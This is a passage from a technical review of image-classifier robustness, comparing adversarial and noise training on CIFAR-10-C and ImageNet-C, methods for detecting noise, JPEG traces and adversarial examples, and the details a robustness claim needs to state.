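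The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that adversarial training helps with Gaussian noise, the distortion that Ford and colleagues' theory covers. Ford and colleagues had also found that it can reduce accuracy on other distortions. In their study, according to Yin and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%.

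### An explanation by frequency

Yin and colleagues explain the mixed results by the spatial frequencies each distortion changes. Noise has far more high-frequency energy than a photograph, and blur removes high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. If noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad shapes, they should help with noise and blur but make fog and low contrast more harmful.

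Researchers added single waves with an L2 norm of 4 to CIFAR-10 images and measured the error rate at every frequency for networks trained ordinarily, with noise, and adversarially. The ordinary network resisted only the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but narrowed the range of low frequencies that the network resisted.

A second test used random noise limited to certain frequencies, always with the same L2 norm. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, but did much worse than both when it contained only high frequencies.

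The results on CIFAR-10-C mostly follow the same pattern. The noise-trained network in the table was trained with σ up to 0.1, and the accuracies are averages over five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
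| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Motion blur is an exception, since noise training made it slightly more harmful even though it removes fine detail.

On CIFAR-10, robustness to noise does carry over to JPEG compression. Noise training raised accuracy under JPEG by almost 11 points, more than training on the benchmark's other corruptions did (88.1%). On ImageNet, however, noise training with σ up to 0.4 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under JPEG by less than 4 points, from 66.3% to 70.0%. Similarly, a filter that removes high frequencies helped with JPEG on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Both results suggest that JPEG's damage is more concentrated in fine detail on CIFAR-10's small images than on ImageNet's. None of these experiments trained a network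 on JPEG images alone, so they don't show whether robustness to compression carries over to noise or attacks.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with an ordinary limit on pixel changes sometimes improved robustness to worst-case changes in JPEG's coefficients. But training against one attack did not always improve robustness to another, and sometimes reduced it.

### Three summaries of one experiment

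The CIFAR-10-C results also show that the size of the gain from adversarial training depends on how it is measured. Adversarial training raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%. Dividing by clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues do, makes the gain look much larger, from 0.80 to 0.93, because the adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean images. With this method, the score for reduced contrast rises from 0.85 to 0.88, even though accuracy on those images fell by 5 points.

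A third summary, the mean corruption error, leads to the opposite conclusion. It is the network's error rate on each corruption divided by the ordinary network's, averaged over all corruptions and multiplied by 100. The adversarially trained network scored 108, worse than the ordinary network's 100. Adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13% on brightness changes and from 10% to 27% on fog. Both ratios are above 2.5, so these two corruptions outweigh many improvements on harder ones.

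Someone could therefore use the same 15 accuracies to argue that adversarial training helps a lot, helps a little or does harm. The accuracies on individual corruptions, together with clean accuracy, are more informative than any of the three summaries.

### Limits of the frequency account

Frequency alone does not explain whether robustness to one distortion carries over to another. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency "fog noise", which is random noise with the same average energy as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as they expected, but more sensitive to fog. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe.

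Yin and colleagues suggest the reason is that most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones. Another possible reason is that an energy spectrum leaves out how the waves line up with each other and with the picture, so fog noise and real fog can have identical spectra and still look quite different.

Sensitivity to frequency also varies between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured it without testing each frequency separately. They took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the image and calculated the share of its energy in each frequency band. The shares depended on the dataset, training method and architecture, so a trade-off on CIFAR-10 may take a different form elsewhere. Their measure gives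 only relative sensitivity, so two networks with the same profile could differ greatly in robustness. It also describes the response to very small changes, whereas the waves in the heat maps were fairly strong.

More varied training images avoid much of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images. After they removed its brightness and contrast changes, which would have overlapped with the test, it still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86.1%. Accuracy was about 95% on fog and reduced contrast, and it fell only on pixelated images. Laugros and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the same variety would help against attacks.

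### Transfer between kinds of random noise

Even for random noise, the evidence on transfer looks contradictory. Laugros and colleagues trained one network on Gaussian noise, one on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and one on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas. Each network scored at least 0.96 on all three noises, while an ordinary network scored 0.79 to 0.87.

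Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that robustness to one kind of noise did not carry over to another. They trained networks to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as "bicycle" and "oven", using images with either salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise, in which every change within a fixed range is equally likely. Each network did well on the noise it had trained on but was close to random guessing on the other, even though the two look much alike to people. Adding more distortions to the training made little difference. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises were 11% to 14% accurate on the missing one, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

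The strength of the noise is probably an important part of the explanation. Geirhos and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding noise. Uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.115. Relative to the reduced contrast, this is equivalent to σ = 0.38 on a normal picture, which is the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C for full-sized images. Three of their eight uniform-noise settings were stronger than this, and their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels.

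In Laugros and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the ordinary network lost at most 21% of its accuracy under noise, so a network needed only a modest improvement to score well on a new kind of noise.

The reduced contrast may also have given the network a shortcut. It confines the picture's values to the range from 0.35 to 0.65, while salt-and-pepper noise sets pixels to exactly 0 or 1, so a network could learn to ignore every pixel at those two extremes and use only the rest. This would work very well on salt-and-pepper noise but would not help with uniform noise, which alters every pixel. In full-contrast pictures, some undistorted pixels are also black or white, so the shortcut is less reliable. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

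Laugros and colleagues also mixed clean pictures into the training, whereas Geirhos and colleagues' single-noise networks never saw an ordinary colour picture. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks trained on everything but one noise did see ordinary colour pictures and still failed on that noise.

At the noise strengths used in standard benchmarks, training on one kind of noise improved accuracy on another. The CIFAR-10 network that Yin and colleagues trained only on Gaussian noise reached 83% accuracy on impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, compared with 54% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, the same kind of training raised accuracy on impulse noise from 42% to 68%. Robustness to one random noise thus seems to extend to others at moderate strengths but not at extreme ones.

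### Choosing the strength of training

A network can even become too specialised in one strength of a single type of noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to every CIFAR-10 training image. The network's loss was lowest when the noise was slightly under σ = 0.05 and rose when it was weaker or stronger. A network trained with σ = 0.1 noise on only half of its images largely avoided this problem.

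Noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it, which helps explain the effect. Training on these copies lowers the average loss in the shell but doesn't guarantee low loss closer to the image. Adversarial training searches for the highest loss anywhere within a set distance of the image, so it also covers the region inside the shell.

Kireev and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. For each method, they chose the noise level or budget that gave the best results. The columns for corrupted images give averages over the 15 common corruptions, which include Gaussian noise.

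| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

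On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every training image slightly lowered accuracy on common corruptions, while adding it to half the images raised accuracy by almost 8 points. Researchers who tested only the first method would conclude that noise training does not help with common corruptions.

The budget matters just as much in adversarial training. With an L∞ budget of 1/255, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 82.7%. With the more usual 8/255, it was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% from ordinary training. Kireev and colleagues attribute this drop to larger budgets reducing accuracy on clean images, which lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. Many earlier papers that found no benefit from adversarial training used published networks without adjusting the budget.

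However, the usual budget sometimes works. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had a different design, beat the ordinary one by almost 4 points on average. On ImageNet-100, the gains from a well-chosen budget were no more than 1 point. On CIFAR-10, every method in the detailed comparison, including noise training, made fog and reduced contrast more harmful.

Kireev and colleagues tuned the training on the same corruptions they used for the final test, which could have inflated the results. They report that tuning on a separate set of corruptions led to the same outcome.

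Adversarial training with a small budget can improve robustness to much larger corruptions. The best L2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while typical corruptions are about ten times as long. The half-space formula suggests a possible reason, which is that moving the boundary a short distance away in the most harmful direction moves it much further away in a random direction. Resistance to attacks extends little beyond the budget used in training, so a network trained at 1/255 to handle corruptions should not be expected to withstand attacks at 8/255. Adversarial training can serve both goals, but the best settings for each differ.

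### Network capacity

If a network is fragile simply because it has too little capacity, both kinds of robustness should decline together as capacity shrinks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their work on superposition by passing the output of a vision transformer through a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before classifying images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked the model using PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

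| Units in the bottleneck | Clean images | Common corruptions | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell by 27 points as the bottleneck tightened, while accuracy under attack fell by only 2 points. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not a general effect of reduced capacity. The clearest evidence is the widest network, which had enough capacity to do well on clean and corrupted images but was still very vulnerable to attack.

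The experiment is weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Accuracy on clean images fell even more than accuracy on corrupted ones. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, which Laugros and colleagues use in their scores, stayed between 0.85 and 0.87 at every width. So the narrow bottleneck made the network worse at recognising images in general, but didn't make corruptions relatively more harmful. Accuracy under attack also started so low that it had little room to fall.

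### The amount of training data

Larger training sets might improve both kinds of robustness without any special training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 published models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, artistic versions of the objects, and the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Despite the paper's title, none of them used a model's gradient or searched for a harmful perturbation, so the study measures average-case robustness to a broad set of distortions.

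The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are changed. Averaged over the six categories, it fell by 3.16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger (the logarithms of data size and model size have a correlation of 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

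As datasets grow from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first estimate implies a fall of 13.5 points and the second a fall of 2 points. The second is a better estimate of the effect of more data on a model of fixed size, although 36 models is a small sample for separating two correlated factors.

Model size and the number of training images do not account for some of the best results. The largest DINO v2 model, trained on 142 million images, had a success rate of 10.3%, about half of the 20.4% that the joint formula predicts. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of those images. That is plausible, but DINO v2 also differs from the other models in its training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

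Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered with coloured geometric masks. The resulting robustness carried over to masks with different shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in unfamiliar colours. They left gradient-based attacks to future work, so the trends they found for data and model size may not hold for adversarial perturbations.

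## Identifying the distortion in a single image

Someone who has only the altered image x′ can't subtract the original to find δ. Software can still often recognise noise and JPEG compression, because each leaves the same kind of trace in every picture, but adversarial perturbations are much harder to recognise.

### Estimating the noise level

The usual way to estimate σ is to look at detail so fine that the photograph itself contributes little to it. A wavelet transform separates an image into averages and differences at several scales. In the simplest version, the Haar transform, a 2 × 2 square with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row has the diagonal coefficient

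(a − b − c + d)/2

A smooth brightness gradient cancels out of this sum, but independent noise does not. Four independent errors, each with variance σ², give the coefficient a variance of 4σ²/4 = σ², so in smooth areas the standard deviation of the finest coefficients equals that of the noise.

Edges produce a few very large coefficients, which would distort an ordinary standard deviation. *Risk Estimation Without Using Stein's Lemma* (2014) therefore uses the median:

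estimated σ = median of |coefficients| / 0.6745

Dividing the median size of the coefficients by 0.6745 gives an estimate of the noise's standard deviation, σ, because half of all draws from a normal distribution centered on zero lie within 0.6745σ of zero. Suppose five coefficients are 3, −5, 1, −7 and 90, the last from an edge. Their median size is 5, so the estimate is 7.4, whereas their root mean square, which the edge inflates, is 40.5.

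*Hyperparameter selection for Discrete Mumford-Shah* (2021) calls this the most common method and applies it to the horizontal, vertical and diagonal coefficients together. Its denoising results were similar whether it used the estimated σ or the true one.

The estimate is too high if much of the picture has fine texture, such as grass. When the finest scale may contain a lot of real detail, *Resolution-Adaptive Compact-Support Priors for Bayesian Wavelet Denoising* (2026) allows pooling the two or three finest scales instead. The constant 0.6745 also assumes Gaussian noise. For Laplace noise the constant is 0.4901, so using 0.6745 underestimates σ by 27%. The estimate is also too low for blurred noise, because blurring removes energy from the finest scale.

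The formula returns a noise level for any image, including one an attacker has altered. In a smooth area, a gradient-sign perturbation with budget ε, whose signs are unrelated from pixel to pixel, produces coefficients of 0, ±ε and ±2ε. Their median size is ε, so the formula gives a noise level of about 1.5ε. An attack at 8/255 would get the same estimate as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.047.

### Traces of JPEG compression

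*Image compression using anti-forensics method* (2013) describes two traces that JPEG leaves in an image. The cosine coefficients become multiples of the quantisation step, and the pixel values jump at the borders of the 8 × 8 blocks.

To find the first trace, software cuts the picture into blocks, applies the cosine transform again and plots a histogram of the coefficients at each frequency. An uncompressed photograph gives a smooth histogram. After compression with a step of 16, the coefficients cluster around 0, ±16, ±32 and so on, with gaps between the clusters. The decoder rounds pixels to whole levels, which spreads each cluster by a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the gaps stay clear unless the step is very small. At quality 100, where every step is 1, neighbouring clusters overlap and partly fill the gaps.

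The spacing of the clusters also gives the quantization step. Coefficients of 31.8, −16.1, 0.2 and 48.3 fit a step of 16 but not a step of 12. They also fit steps of 8, 4 and 2, so the natural choice is the largest step that fits. Fan and de Queiroz (2003), in *Identification of Bitmap Compression History*, choose the step that makes the observed coefficients most probable. If every coefficient at some frequency was rounded to zero, there is no spacing to measure, and the step could be any sufficiently large number.

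*JPEG Compression History Estimation for Color Images* (Neelamani, de Queiroz and colleagues, 2006) extended the problem to colour pictures whose compression settings have been lost. A JPEG file contains its quantisation table, but converting the file to another format discards the table. The method of Nikoukhah, Colom and colleagues (2022) therefore uses only the pixel values, not the file's header or metadata.

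The second trace, the block grid, helps when someone has cropped the picture. Cutting three columns off the left edge moves the first block border from column 8 to column 5. If software divides the picture into blocks starting from the new corner, their coefficients are no longer multiples of the quantization steps, but it can try all 64 possible positions of the grid. According to *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020), forensic methods can detect repeated compression whether or not the grids line up, and can distinguish between different JPEG programs.

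A typical phone photograph has been through JPEG twice by the time it has been shared online, according to *In-Depth DCT Coefficient Distribution Analysis for First Quantization Estimation* (2020). *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) shows the result for quality 70 followed by quality 90. With the standard's sample table, the quantization step for one low frequency is 7 the first time and 2 the second. The first compression leaves multiples of 7, and dividing these by 2 gives 0, 3.5, 7, 10.5 and 14. After rounding, almost no coefficients have the values 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 9, and the pattern repeats every 7. A single compression at quality 90 would leave no such pattern, so a region pasted in from another picture can stand out.

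Later distortions can hide these traces. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.04, for example, almost completely fills the gaps between multiples of 16.

### Why adversarial perturbations have no fixed signature

Noise estimation and JPEG forensics both work because the process that made the distortion is known and does not change. An adversarial perturbation has to make a classifier fail while staying within a size budget, and many different patterns can do that. Its spectrum, for example, varies with the attack, the network and the dataset. An attacker who knows which statistic a detector measures can also search for a perturbation that keeps that statistic normal.

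Most detectors therefore examine how the network responds to the image. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar et al., 2026) describes two well-known examples. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal activations lie from the average for the nearest class, relative to how much they normally vary. Feature squeezing smooths the image slightly and measures how much the network's output probabilities change. If the probabilities for two classes go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The detector flags the image if the score is above a set threshold. Other detectors use the network's uncertainty.

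All these signals can also respond to harmless disturbances. A detector tested only on clean and adversarial images might have learned to detect any change to an image, and it would then flag every grainy photograph. To check for this, researchers can include noisy images in the test and count any that the detector flags as errors.

### Two early studies with noisy controls

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) combines two measures to detect adversarial images. The first, density, is how close the activity in the network's last hidden layer is to its activity on training images of the predicted class. The second, uncertainty, is how much the network's outputs vary over 50 runs, each with a random selection of its units switched off.

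For each attack, "Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts" compared the adversarial images with an equal number of noisy controls. When the attack changed all the pixels, the controls had Gaussian noise with the same average L2 norm as the adversarial perturbations. When it changed only some pixels, the controls had the same number of randomly chosen pixels set to black or white. A simple classifier then used density and uncertainty to separate the adversarial images from a single class of clean and noisy images.

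The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean or noisy one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Attack | Average L2 norm | More uncertain than its noisy control | Lower density than its noisy control | AUC, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step | 2.74 | 68.2% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
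| Many steps, stopping at the boundary | 0.48 | 83.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| Many steps, continuing past the boundary | 2.14 | 3.6% | 99.1% | 95.4% |
| Few pixels, chosen by their effect | 3.45 | 87.4% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner optimisation | 2.70 | 88.2% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

Over all attacks, the AUC was 85.5% on CIFAR-10, 92.6% on MNIST and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The third row shows why one measure isn't enough. When an image is pushed far past the decision boundary, the network's wrong answer has unusually low uncertainty, so the uncertainty measure fails completely to detect the image, but density still does.

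On MNIST, 92.2% of the gradient-sign images had higher uncertainty than their clean originals, but only 79.5% had higher uncertainty than their noisy controls. Some of the increase therefore comes from disturbing the image at all, and comparing only with clean images would have overstated the attack's effect.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the same kind of controls with a different measure. Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a region multiplies its size by 4 in two dimensions and by 8 in three, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to an image's k nearest neighbours, from nearest to farthest, the estimate is

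−1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a dimension of 1.7. Distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because neighbours in a space with many dimensions are typically almost equally far away. Ma and colleagues expected high values for adversarial images, which lie slightly outside the region of normal images and can have neighbours from several classes.

Ma and colleagues computed the measure from the activations in every layer of the network, comparing each image with a batch of 100 normal ones. At the final layer on CIFAR-10, the score curves for normal and noisy images overlapped, while adversarial images scored much higher. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10, including results from their own test of the 2017 measures.

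| Attack | Density and uncertainty | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, one step | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| Many steps, stopping at the boundary | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| Many steps, continuing past the boundary | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Few pixels, chosen by their effect | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner optimisation | 93.8% | 98.9% |

On CIFAR-10, each study's own detector did worst against the one-step attack, but on MNIST and SVHN it did worst against other attacks.

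Matching the noise to the attack in size makes the comparison fair but leaves stronger noise untested. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise of the same length as the gradient-sign perturbations in the 2017 study has σ = 0.05, and noise of the same length as the shortest perturbations has σ below 0.01. CIFAR-10-C includes noise up to σ = 0.10, so a detector could pass these controls and still raise false alarms on noisier photographs. Neither study used JPEG images as controls. A later review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), retested eight detectors and kept noise as the control for the 2017 method, again scaled to the size of the attack.

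Attackers who adapt to the detector are a more serious problem. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that ten detectors all failed when the attacker computed the perturbation to evade them. Ma and colleagues tried this kind of attack on their own detector by adding the dimensionality score at one layer to the search. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images, but a different search might still succeed. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that the measure was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker computed the perturbation on a different network, which requires no knowledge of the detector.

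### A detector with a claimed guarantee

In October 2026, Kaul and colleagues presented a detector that they describe as the first with a rigorous theory behind it. The detector represents each image in two ways and checks whether the representations agree.

The first representation is the network's embedding. The second comes from prime quantisation, which multiplies each pixel value by 10ᵏ, drops any fraction and moves the resulting number to a neighbouring prime. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether the number moves down or up. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the final value is 0.37 or 0.41. A value of 0.385 also becomes 38, so the rounding removes the difference between the two values.

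The detector finds the image's eight nearest neighbours among reference images in each representation. It compares the two groups using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches the points of two sets as well as possible and measures how much their internal distances still differ. Two triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5 have a distance of zero, wherever they are. The detector makes a similar comparison with three cluster centres, and also compares the neighbours' class labels. A support vector machine uses the six resulting numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

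The proposed explanation is that an attack moves the embedding towards another class but hardly changes the prime-quantised image, so the two neighbourhoods stop matching. The reported results make this doubtful. Accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for every k from 3 to 8, yet at k = 8 the primes are so close together that rounding changes a pixel by less than a thousandth of a level. The quantised image is then almost identical to the unquantised image and keeps the perturbation. It is hard to reconcile accuracy that barely depends on the coarseness of quantisation with another experiment in the paper, in which prime quantisation reached 94% accuracy and uniform quantisation only 62%.

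The guarantee depends on two conditions: a margin τ separates the Gromov–Wasserstein distances of clean images from those of adversarial ones, and the computed distance is within τ/3 of the true one. When both hold, a threshold in the middle of the margin makes no errors, so the error rate is at most the probability that at least one condition fails. The guarantee applies to a threshold on a single distance between local neighbourhoods, not to the support vector machine or the cluster centres that the actual detector uses.

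Kaul and colleagues also argue that the margin exists and grows with the budget ε, but their assumptions don't establish this. Their main assumption is that the average squared movement of the embedding is at most proportional to ε², which would be true even if the perturbation barely moved the embedding. The paper's explicit lower bound on the separation shrinks as ε grows. One supporting theorem assumes that an attacked image keeps the same nearest neighbours in the embedding, although the detector relies on such images moving towards another class.

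The experimental results are strong, whatever the explanation. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was 97.8% against PGD and above 95% for twelve of thirteen attacks. The exception was Gaussian blur, at 85.7%. Counting blur as an attack is odd, because it doesn't depend on the classifier and is a common corruption that a detector should arguably ignore.

Even at this accuracy, the detector would raise many false alarms where attacks are rare. It caught 97.2% of the PGD images. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the overall accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the clean ones. At those rates, among 100,000 images of which 100 were adversarial, it would catch about 97 and raise about 1,600 false alarms.

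Kaul and colleagues checked whether the detector simply reacts to noise by testing it on the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. They report an accuracy of 96.43% and an AUC of 0.99, and conclude that it does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks. However, they don't specify which images counted as positive. The result supports their conclusion if the task was to separate noisy images from adversarial ones, but if it was to separate noisy images from clean ones, the detector reacts strongly to noise. They list JPEG compression among the benchmark's corruptions but give no result for it, so the detector's false positive rate on ordinary compressed photographs is unknown.

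Adaptive attacks lowered the detector's accuracy to between 84% and 90% on three datasets of small images. The attacker knew the whole design except the secret bits, and searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier while keeping both representations close to those of the original image, averaged over guesses at the bits. These attacks did not target the six numbers or the support vector machine's output directly, so an attack that did might lower the accuracy further.

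## What a robustness claim must state

No experiment could refute the claim that a model "is robust to image distortions", because the claim leaves the distortions unspecified. *RobustBench*, the paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that documents a public leaderboard, describes two CIFAR-10 networks whose ranking depends on the distortion. On images with the most severe fog, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate and a network adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images was 31.1% accurate. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the ordinary network was 0% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 59.5% accurate.

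### The missing details

A testable claim needs at least seven details. The table gives an example of what goes wrong without each.

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The distortion | A network that resists attacks may do badly in fog |
| Its severity, or its norm and budget | Gaussian noise at severity 1 has σ = 0.08 on full-sized images but 0.04 on small ones |
| Average or worst case | A network can classify 99% of noisy copies correctly and still have an error within the budget on every image |
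| What the attacker knows | A ResNet-50 behind JPEG kept 66% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the compression and 5% against one who imitated it |
| Where compression takes place | JPEG after an attack can remove part of the perturbation, but JPEG before an attack removes none of it |
| The format of the test images | One network was 57% accurate on noisy images in memory and 10% accurate on stored JPEGs |
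| Accuracy on clean images | A weak network can lose little accuracy because it had little to lose |

The last row applies even to the well-known comparison between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much older network. Croce and colleagues report that the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 76.7% on clean images to 39.5% on ImageNet-C, while AlexNet's falls from 56.2% to 21.1%. ResNet-50 is far more accurate on the corrupted images, but its drop of 37 percentage points is slightly larger than AlexNet's 35. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score based on the increase in error, and by that score they found almost no progress between AlexNet and the ResNets.

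A claim about adversarial perturbations should also name the attack, because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. On a sample of 50 images, the network trained with extra unlabelled data was 58% accurate under a basic PGD attack. Its accuracy fell to 52% under two PGD variants that were more elaborate, run one after the other with the same budget.

A claim of robustness to common corruptions should state whether the network was trained on the test distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training and ask researchers who do it to say so clearly. RobustBench attaches a note to one network trained on Gaussian noise, because its CIFAR-10-C test includes that noise.

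### Rewriting the sentence

"Robust to adversarial perturbations" is a more specific claim than "robust to image distortions" because it excludes distortions such as fog, but it doesn't give the size of the perturbation. Adding "with an L∞ budget of 8/255" sets the maximum size. The claim must also state what the attacker knows, whether the image is compressed before it reaches the classifier, and the classifier's accuracy on both adversarial and clean images.

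One adversarially trained network from 2021 appears on RobustBench's leaderboards for both attacks and corruptions, so its published scores can fill in the whole claim:

> The network is 92.23% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy averages 82.82% on CIFAR-10-C, across 15 corruptions at five severities, with the images read from uncompressed files. Its accuracy is 66.56% under the strongest known attack when the attacker knows the network's parameters and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attacked images are not compressed before the network classifies them.

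Other researchers can check every part of this. Anyone who runs the network on the same files should reproduce the first two figures. The third is only an upper bound on worst-case robustness.

The rewritten claim is also much narrower than the original sentence. It does not cover larger photographs, perturbations measured in another norm, or the network's accuracy in fog alone, which the average over 15 corruptions hides.

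### How two benchmarks fill in the details

ImageNet-C and RobustBench specify most of these details in advance. RobustBench has leaderboards for both corruptions and attacks, but the table describes only the attack leaderboards.

| Detail | ImageNet-C | RobustBench, attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 15 common corruptions | Adversarial perturbations towards any wrong label |
| Strength | Five severities of each | L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, or L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 |
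| Average or worst case | Average | Worst case, as far as the attacks can find it |
| Attacker's knowledge | No attacker | Full access to the network |
| Test images | Lightly compressed JPEG files | Clean images, which the attack alters in memory |
| Compression after the distortion | Yes, when the files were saved | None |
| Clean accuracy | Listed beside the score | Listed beside the score |

In the notes to their benchmark code, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer their stored files to corruptions computed in memory, because the files make the evaluation deterministic and consistent. However, the files are JPEGs, so every score on the noisy images also includes the effect of JPEG compression. Either choice can be reasonable, but testers should state which one they made when they report a score.

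RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. Three use the network's gradients, and the fourth uses only its outputs.

A fixed attack works reliably only on some kinds of defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which defences RobustBench accepts. A network's gradients must generally not be zero, its output must involve no randomness, and it must not run an optimisation while classifying. Exact JPEG compression in front of a classifier would usually break the first rule, and adding random noise to the input would break the second. A RobustBench score therefore provides little information about these kinds of defence.

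AutoAttack can miss errors even in the networks that RobustBench accepts. RobustBench also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and ranks each network by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. One network would have ranked first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with its 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack that worked around one of its components reduced this to 73.10%, which put it second. Another network, which classifies images by solving a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators added perturbations computed on a related network.

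### The leading scores

The table shows the best scores on five leaderboards. The scores on the two attack leaderboards date from April and May 2026. The CIFAR-10-C scores date from August 2025, and Hendrycks and Dietterich last updated their own ImageNet-C leaderboard in 2022.

| Leaderboard | Measure | Best score | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of 8/255 | Accuracy under attack | 73.71% | 0% |
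| RobustBench, ImageNet, L∞ budget of 4/255 | Accuracy under attack | 59.68% | 0% |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10-C | Average accuracy | 92.78% | 73.46% |
| RobustBench, ImageNet-C | Average accuracy | 67.55% | 39.48% |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 only | Mean corruption error | 53.6% | 76.7% |

The last row uses the mean corruption error (mCE), here calculated relative to AlexNet's errors, so AlexNet scores 100%. Lower is better, and an mCE of 53.6% does not mean that the network misclassifies 53.6% of the images.

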